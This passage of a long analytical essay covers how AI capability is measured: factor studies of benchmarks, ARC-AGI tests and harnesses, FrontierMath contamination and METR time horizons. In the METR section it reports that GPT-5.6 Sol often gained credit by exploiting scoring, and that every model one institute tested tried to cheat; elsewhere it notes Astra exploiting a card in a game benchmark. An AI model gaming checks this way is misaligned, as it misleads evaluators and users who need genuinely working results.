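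Filling in missing scores with averages from similar models can exaggerate the general component. Suppose scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.5 among models that took both, but half the models skipped the second test. Replacing each missing score with the average second-test score of five models that scored the same on the first test raises the correlation across all models to about 0.60. The averages follow the general trend but lose most of the individual variation that real scores would have.

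Filling in missing scores could also strengthen the second component. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so a filled-in score may copy the family's usual pattern. Testing whether a component is significant by comparing it with random data would be too lenient if the random data didn't have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

In the two-test example, filling in missing scores would not create a correlation on average if the true one were zero. The index's program also fits only existing results, and one number still predicts most of them well. The general pattern is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Claudiness is less certain, but the misfits on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench support it without relying on filled-in scores.

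### The "deep" and "contingent" accounts

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large general component. In the "deep" account, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" account, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Customers want all of these abilities, so developers pay to improve them all and release the improvements together.

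The contingent account could explain the same correlations. For example, a school with more money may have a better orchestra and swimming team, even though musical skill does not improve swimming.

If the deep account is right, high scores on many benchmarks should carry over to tasks nobody prepared for. Under the contingent account, broad gains mainly show that developers prepared broadly, so breadth is weaker evidence of flexibility. Progress could continue, but Epoch AI notes that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." If investment fell, models would stop improving at skills that developers no longer paid for.

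Past AI systems include both narrow and general ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent account. If one ability determined everything, Anthropic's work on coding should also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, and it did not. Epoch AI thinks companies' spending on specialised practice tasks, such as reinforcement learning environments, could be stronger evidence. But a developer might buy such tasks even if training on them improved performance on every kind of task.

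*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) also finds differences between companies. It compares coding scores on SWE-bench with science scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten developers. The two scores have a correlation of 0.72, but the slope of the relationship varies fivefold between developers, so how much one score rises with the other depends on who built the model. Some of this variation is surely chance, because there are only three or four models per developer on average.

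I think the best evidence that one general ability explains scores on many benchmarks is that the benchmarks agreed more closely after Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same practice. If the agreement came from developers' separate investments, equal practice should have weakened it. However, the models in that experiment were fairly small and differed greatly in size, so the result may be better evidence about the amount of pretraining than about the later, more targeted training of the leading commercial models.

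Another way to compare the accounts would be to check whether mathematics and software skills have improved at the same rate over several years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores the two fields separately, but it cannot be used for this check because Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each field, which makes both scores rise at about the same long-run pace.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still leaves the choice between the accounts open. It suggests that gains on the index may come largely from how long a system can keep reasoning coherently. That would be a single cause of better scores on many tests, as in the deep account, but a much more specific one than general intelligence.

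The accounts could also each be partly right. Pretraining could supply a general ability that rises with each generation, while later training adds skills that vary by company. This would produce a large first component and a small second one that separates companies, as in Epoch AI's data.

### Independent factor studies

Other researchers have used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that separates what tests share from what is specific to each. A test's "loading" on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. With only one factor, the squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains.

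Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models in Danish and found a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, using scores collected by Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to models released between 2019 and 2025.

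| Study | Data | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 33% of the variance the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 tests | 65.6% |
| *Danoliteracy* | 8 tests | 75% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and tests. Using fewer tests also tends to raise the share of variance that the largest component captures. Even if five tests are completely unrelated, that component captures at least 20% of the variance, compared with about 5% for 20 tests. Krakauer's 90% still implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9 between the five tests. But the choice of tests matters a lot, because he also found almost no correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of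 knowledge and reasoning.

The disagreement between one factor and three is smaller than it looks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The three factors therefore overlap, and a different method might represent that overlap as a general factor.

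Ilić and Gignac's results show that a general factor can be strong without fully explaining test scores. A standard check suggested that their data had one dimension, but a one-factor model fit poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.9. A two-factor model's fit was acceptable at best, and its factors had a correlation of 0.78. Ilić and Gignac then tried a model with a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor for some of them. The average loading was 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the narrower one.

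A strong common factor may also reflect the choice of tests more than the abilities of the models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variance in each. The paper treats this partly as a limitation of current evaluation, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Ten tests that all reward long, careful reasoning in text would produce one factor even if models also had unrelated abilities that no test covered.

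Measurement errors could make a common factor look weaker or stronger than it is. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and argue that the leaderboard's combined scores contain substantial noise. Independent noise in each test lowers the correlations between tests. But if a model often loses marks because it writes answers in a format the grading software cannot read, its scores will be too low on many tests at once, which raises the correlations.

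### Why a factor among models may mean something different

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Factor studies of AI use his approach, but a group of models differs from a group of people in ways that affect the result.

One difference is the range of ability. If researchers tested children aged 4 to 16 together, they would find a strong general factor even if skills were unrelated among children of the same age, because older children do better at nearly everything. Likewise, studies of models often combine systems of very different ages and sizes. For instance, Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so about half of its variation is associated with model size.

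Models also differ from people in that developers can choose their training data by checking what raises benchmark scores. People can practise for an intelligence test, but their whole education isn't chosen this way. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether their results indicate "artificial general intelligence or achievement", where achievement means what someone has already learned. Either could produce a general factor. For example, students with good teachers in every subject will do better in every subject, whether or not they are quicker to learn something new.

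The *ADELE technical blog* adds that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI may need different ones. The blog cites the conflicting results of Burnell and colleagues and of Ilić and Gignac as a sign that studies of AI models have not used tests this broad.

Factor analysis can also miss an ability that all the models lack, because it uses only differences between their scores. If no model could learn a job from a month of experience, every model would score zero on a test of that skill. Those scores would not correlate with scores on any other test, and the general factor could look just as strong as before.

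### Attempts at an unusual benchmark

To test the two accounts more directly, Epoch AI proposed finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure the models have not been trained on it, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. The deep account predicts that they will, while the contingent account predicts little relationship, because no developer has paid for that skill. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which could make famous examples misleading.

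Epoch AI has since built something close to this, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a set of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A model has to find the single best move in each position. Epoch AI keeps the game secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. In *9 big questions*, Epoch AI reports that AI systems have improved at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that anyone gave them additional training on the game.

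This favours the deep account, or at least a version in which skills carry over to related tasks. It is not decisive, because practice at a well-known game, or at other games, may help with a variant of it. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) offers a comparison, with the same format but a game that models have certainly read about. If capability predicted success equally well in both, preparation for a particular game would seem less important.

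A second candidate is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which is based on a fairly obscure board game. Epoch AI plots each model's score on it against the capabilities index. Early models scored well below an expert player, and average scores first rose above the human median with GPT-6 Astra. Such a jump does not by itself contradict a steadily rising general ability, because under the index's S-shaped formula, scores on a hard test rise slowly at first and then quickly. But part of Astra's initial jump came from exploiting a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, and Epoch AI has since banned that card.

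Release dates complicate both tests, as they do the correlations between ordinary benchmarks, because newer models could score higher on both the index and an unusual game for many reasons. A stronger test would compare models released within a few months of each other. If those with higher index scores were also consistently better at the secret game, release dates could not explain the relationship.

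## Tests built from tasks the model cannot have prepared for

Epoch AI's secret game follows the older idea of testing a system on tasks it could not have practised. The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this idea in 2019.

### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging a system by its skill at a task. With unlimited training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, so the skill tells us little about how the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

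skill reached × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems start with the same 10 units of prior knowledge and reach the same skill level at an unfamiliar card game. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 10,000, the first counts as about 500 times as intelligent on this task, because (10 + 10,000) / (10 + 10) ≈ 500. A benchmark that measured only final skill would give them the same score.

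Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, because outsiders don't know what it trained on or how to quantify its prior knowledge. Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoid the problem by controlling both. They require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be rotated, and give just a few examples of each rule.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

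One of the public puzzles shows several pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second, every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. The rule is different in every puzzle, so the solver has to work each one out from scratch.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version.

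| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | About 20% | – |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Top competition result | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 75.7% | – |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| Spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, released version | About 3% | – |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
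| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | About $30 |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |

The competition entries and the commercial models ran on different sets of hidden puzzles, so small gaps between their scores mean little. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that costs differed more than a thousandfold even between systems with similar scores.

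For five years, making language models larger barely improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only with models that reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, takes this as evidence that reasoning models can adapt to new tasks in a way earlier models could not.

But some very narrow systems also do respectably. ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set. Its parameters start at random values, and it trains for about 20 minutes on only the puzzle it is trying to solve. By Chollet's definition it is an impressively efficient learner, yet it can only solve coloured-grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the general worry that his definition is tied so closely to one class of puzzle that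 it may measure aptitude for that class.

### Whether models had learned the format

The test files represent each colour by a digit. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt contained only the digits and never mentioned ARC or colours. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits. A model matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training.

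This shows exposure, but it is weak evidence of how much that exposure raised the score. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help in finding a puzzle's rule, and the public puzzles had been online since 2019. ARC Prize believes a new type of overfitting was helping models on both tests. It admits it cannot tell whether developers did this deliberately, and it doesn't know how large the effect was.

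*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could do it without seeing a single hidden puzzle:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them.
2. A program checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process.

After a model has practised on millions of puzzles, most hidden ones will resemble something it has seen. This is again shallow generalization, and keeping the test private does not prevent it. The winner of the 2025 competition openly took this approach, using computer-generated puzzles. The foundation reported at the time that OpenAI had also trained the preview version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. That is a legitimate use of a training set, but the resulting score does not measure how the model handles a kind of task it is meeting for the first time.

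*PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that has produced the right grid can also reuse the rule in closely related applications, as a person who had understood it could.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player isn't told this, but sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

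There are 135 games, of which 25 are public. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. They also checked that the games differed from each other. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, it gets

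min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and the model's score for a whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it finished.

The squared term makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, and one that used five times the baseline number would score 4%. But inefficiency alone cannot explain the scores at launch, when the best model got 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 6.7% on that game, so the models at launch were making hardly any progress through the games.

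The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A game had to meet this threshold to qualify. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The baseline changed soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and that the top model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%. A revision in April used a player near the middle of those who had finished the level. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%, a small change compared with what came later.

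### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Before any model had beaten ARC-AGI-3, Chollet and the foundation said what a high score would and would not show. At the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), Semafor reported. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that solving the games properly, "without training on millions of games", takes the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale, but that even after a near-perfect score "you cannot say this is human level". Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired to make the games, told Push to Talk that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI had arrived.

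Scores on the hidden games rose within months, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The foundation published a second score for Astra, 99.9%, on the same day.

### The two harnesses

The gap between Astra's scores comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each action, it passes on the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness carries that reasoning over to the next action and summarises the history when it grows too long.

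OpenAI had complained about the simpler design in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised its history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

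The foundation had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. In earlier trials, researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. A harness like that contains its designers' strategies. OpenAI's two settings, however, contain no advice about the games and are the same ones it uses in its ordinary products.

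ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
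| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

When its memory was intact, Astra did almost as well without the extra reasoning. Without that memory, it did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does all its working in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

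The Standard harness treats all developers alike, so 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' results. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes an adapter score with a Standard one.

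The harness cannot explain the whole improvement, though. On the Standard harness, the older model scored 7.8% and the newer one scored 62.7%. When their reasoning was kept, the older model scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and the newer one scored over 96% on the hidden games.

Claude Opus 5 seems to have had the same trouble with memory. According to TNW, the model cleared every level in a harness made by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. Strands Agents was testing its own product, however, and a harness can supply strategies as well as memory.

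### What the foundation concluded

ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even models that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

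Its analysis of the games also shows that Astra kept track of them in a compact notation it invented, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In tu93, using a third harness that let it run code, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. This suggests that Astra worked out the rules. The winner of the 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58%, instead used a small network to guess which actions would change the screen, then explored as widely as it could, trying to win by chance.

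The foundation declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they lack the open-endedness of the real world. Astra also cost much more than the testers, at about $340 for each of the 55 games in the 99.9% run, compared with about $18 for each game a tester finished. Chollet's definition excludes this difference because it is based on experience rather than money.

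Later assessments depended mostly on the definition of AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, though it accepted that Astra learns only within a session and needs close supervision. The AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says that rival developers have no access to the adapter, but TNW says the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Those features work with OpenAI's models, so a rival would have to supply its own equivalent, as Nvidia did for Claude.

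None of this shows whether OpenAI had trained Astra on games made to look like ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's condition about "millions of games" would exclude such training. The foundation tries to report only models without special preparation, but it cannot inspect their training. Three of the games had been public since July 2025, and developers had a little over five months between the full release and Astra's launch. But the hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, so practice would have had to be broad to help this much.

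Astra's results on other tests were mixed. It also did well on Epoch AI's obscure board game, though partly by exploiting one card. But TNW reports that Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch was no higher than that of the model it replaced. A much more capable model should have gained on such a broad set of tests. Artificial Analysis released a version with harder tasks the next day, and after another revision on 7 September Astra tied for first place, so the old index may partly explain the lack of improvement.

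It is reasonable to treat the jump as the real progress that Chollet said it would be, though its breadth is still unproven. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, reached a similar view on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He found the result impressive and called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question".

### FrontierMath

Original mathematics problems can also test a model on tasks it has not encountered. Epoch AI had mathematicians write such problems for FrontierMath and kept nearly all of them private. Each has an answer, such as a large number, that software can check. When Tier 4, the hardest part, opened in July 2025, it had 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them.

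OpenAI, however, paid for the benchmark and received most of the problems with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians had not known. OpenAI agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders cannot verify that it kept that agreement. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 50 problems from OpenAI.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI and 5 of the other 28 private problems. If OpenAI's access to those 28 had inflated the score, the model should have done better on them than on the withheld problems. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so the withheld problems may have been easier, which could hide a small advantage from access.

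FrontierMath's answer key was also flawed. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark after fixing errors in 42% of all problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, as ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* also reports. The model missed only one problem, which it later solved.

Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers and no model gave any of those wrong answers. A perfect model would then have scored 58% on the old version, so today's score was possible only after the corrections. But a model that scored 5% on the old version would have scored only about 9% without the errors (5 / 0.58), so nearly all of the rise must come from better models.

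OpenAI's access can't explain the final score either. If the corrections only repaired or removed problems, at least 13 of the 20 withheld problems were still in the set, and Astra solved at least 12 of those the first time it was scored. Astra may still have been trained on similar mathematics, but that would be comparable to a mathematician studying.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed several figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. OpenAI first gave a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then changed it to 78% and later to 83%.

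### Olympiad problems and First Proof

Competition problems are new every year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Neither company published what its attempt cost. Publicly available models did much worse. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new competitions, gave the best of them 31% on the same problems, too low for a bronze medal.

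These results rule out copied answers, but they are weaker evidence of how models handle unfamiliar kinds of task, because models can train on decades of earlier olympiad problems with full solutions. For research questions, models have fewer similar problems to train on.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but had not published them, and they released the encrypted proofs a week later. The answers are proofs, so experts had to read each attempt.

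In the mathematicians' own trials, publicly available models solved two of the ten questions. OpenAI at first thought six proofs from an unreleased model were probably right, but withdrew one after experts found a fault, leaving five. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, produced six proofs that most of the experts consulted accepted, and gave no solution to the other four questions. Declining to answer is much more useful than offering a wrong proof, which can take a specialist hours to refute.

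Even in this test, a sketch of one proof had already been on its author's website, although the public models failed that question anyway. Astra and its rivals are considerably stronger than February's models, so these failure rates are out of date. They still show that, a few months after AI reached gold-medal performance in competitions, it did not have the same success rate in research.

### Problems that nobody has solved

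Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak into a model's training data. In early 2026, Epoch AI collected some of these problems as *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, choosing ones where a program can check a proposed solution. Within months, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

OpenAI has since made bigger claims. In its July article on ARC-AGI-3, it lists the cycle double cover conjecture among the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved. The conjecture dates from the 1970s. It states that if cutting any single link in a network never splits a connected part in two, the network has a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice.

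A correct solution to a problem that had no existing solution rules out several explanations for high scores on ordinary benchmarks. The model cannot have memorised the answer, picked up clues from the question writer or matched a faulty answer key, and the developer cannot have trained it on reworded copies with solutions.

The problem does have to be unsolved, though. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually done a useful literature search, finding solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. Reliance on published work is milder and harder to detect when a proof combines two known results that nobody had thought to put together. Mathematicians often do this too, and most would count it as a discovery.

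Announcements of solved problems also leave out the attempts that failed. If a company tries 2,000 open problems and solves 40, it can publish an impressive list while failing 98% of the time. A benchmark with a fixed set of problems, such as Epoch AI's, at least shows how many remain unsolved. Open problems vary greatly in how hard people have worked on them, so a solution to a famous one is much stronger evidence than a solution to one that few people have tried.

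Success here may also be limited to tasks whose answers can be checked. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work well in a field if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. A model could therefore prove new theorems and still be poor at deciding which of two job applicants to hire. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended tasks.

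Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result fits this limit less well. The games signal when a player has completed a level, but their designers left out language, cultural symbols and resemblances to existing games, so knowledge of a field should have helped very little. If OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games, the model learned their rules mostly by playing them. That would be evidence of flexibility beyond fields the model already knows, though only for tasks with a definite way to win.

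## Benchmark scores and performance in real work

Success in most paid work depends on whether a manager or customer thinks the result is good enough, and they often haven't said in advance exactly what it should look like. If rising test scores reflect flexible ability, models should be getting better at this kind of work too.

Models usually do worse at real work than their scores suggest, and there are three quite different reasons why this might happen:

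- **Missing ability.** The model cannot do some part of the job at all, such as judging whether a video looks right.
- **Unreliability.** The model can do every part but sometimes slips, and the slips add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 10 steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.
- **Delays in organisations.** The model does its part well, but people still have to review the result, agree on it and find a use for it.

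Repeated attempts at a task help show why an agent fails at it. An agent that fails every time probably lacks an ability, while one that succeeds on some attempts is unreliable. If agents finish many more tasks but the company using them produces little more, something other than those tasks is probably limiting its output.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. This figure refers to human working time, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

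METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls with each doubling of t.

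Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 0.6. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task. It would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks shorter than 7 minutes. METR (2026) notes that some jobs are only worth automating at 98% reliability or better. METR's own tests can't measure reliability that high. Doing so would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

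The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements. If a model improves only on the longest tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at short tasks.

METR's results for GPT-5 show failures from both missing ability and unreliability. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Unreliability may also explain some of the tasks it failed every time, because a model with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail six attempts in a row 53% of the time.

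The horizons are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The horizons also apply mainly to software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen.

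### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models sometimes get credit for a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR normally counts this as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol did it more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software, so the result depended heavily on that choice. METR (2026) published three values:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
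|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 without cheating, cheats on 8 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if they drop them and 70% if they count them as successes. When a test has few long tasks, a difference like this changes the fitted curve substantially.

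None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might otherwise have succeeded. Dropping the attempts in which it cheated removes several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not call any of the resulting values robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

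The problem isn't limited to one company. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that every model it had tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. For an employer, the strictest of the three counts is the most useful, because a program that only satisfies a check is useless to a customer who wanted a working one.

### Tasks inside AI companies

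OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its own staff. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is good evidence that gains carry over to work nobody designed as a test, although it comes from the company that makes the agents.

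The gains look different at different levels of reliability. The last two columns of this table are rough estimates. They come from drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month and assuming the tasks last about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
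| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them.

Ramez Naam, a commentator on technology, compares 80% horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and concludes that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark trends would predict. His case is good at 80% reliability, but the same company's data show much faster progress at 50%.

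Some of the gap also arises because METR's human times come from testers who were new to each project. An expert in the particular field might have been up to ten times faster, so a 10-hour task on METR's scale could take an OpenAI researcher one hour. The remaining gap would then be only three- or fourfold.

Unclear requests, as well as unreliability, could explain why an agent handles many four-hour tasks but fails a fifth of 16-minute ones. If one real task in six is too vague or impossible, no agent can succeed more than 83% of the time, and even an excellent one will have a very short 80% horizon. Naam's OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for this, but its size is uncertain.

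Some evidence also suggests that agents lack certain abilities. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers probably also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

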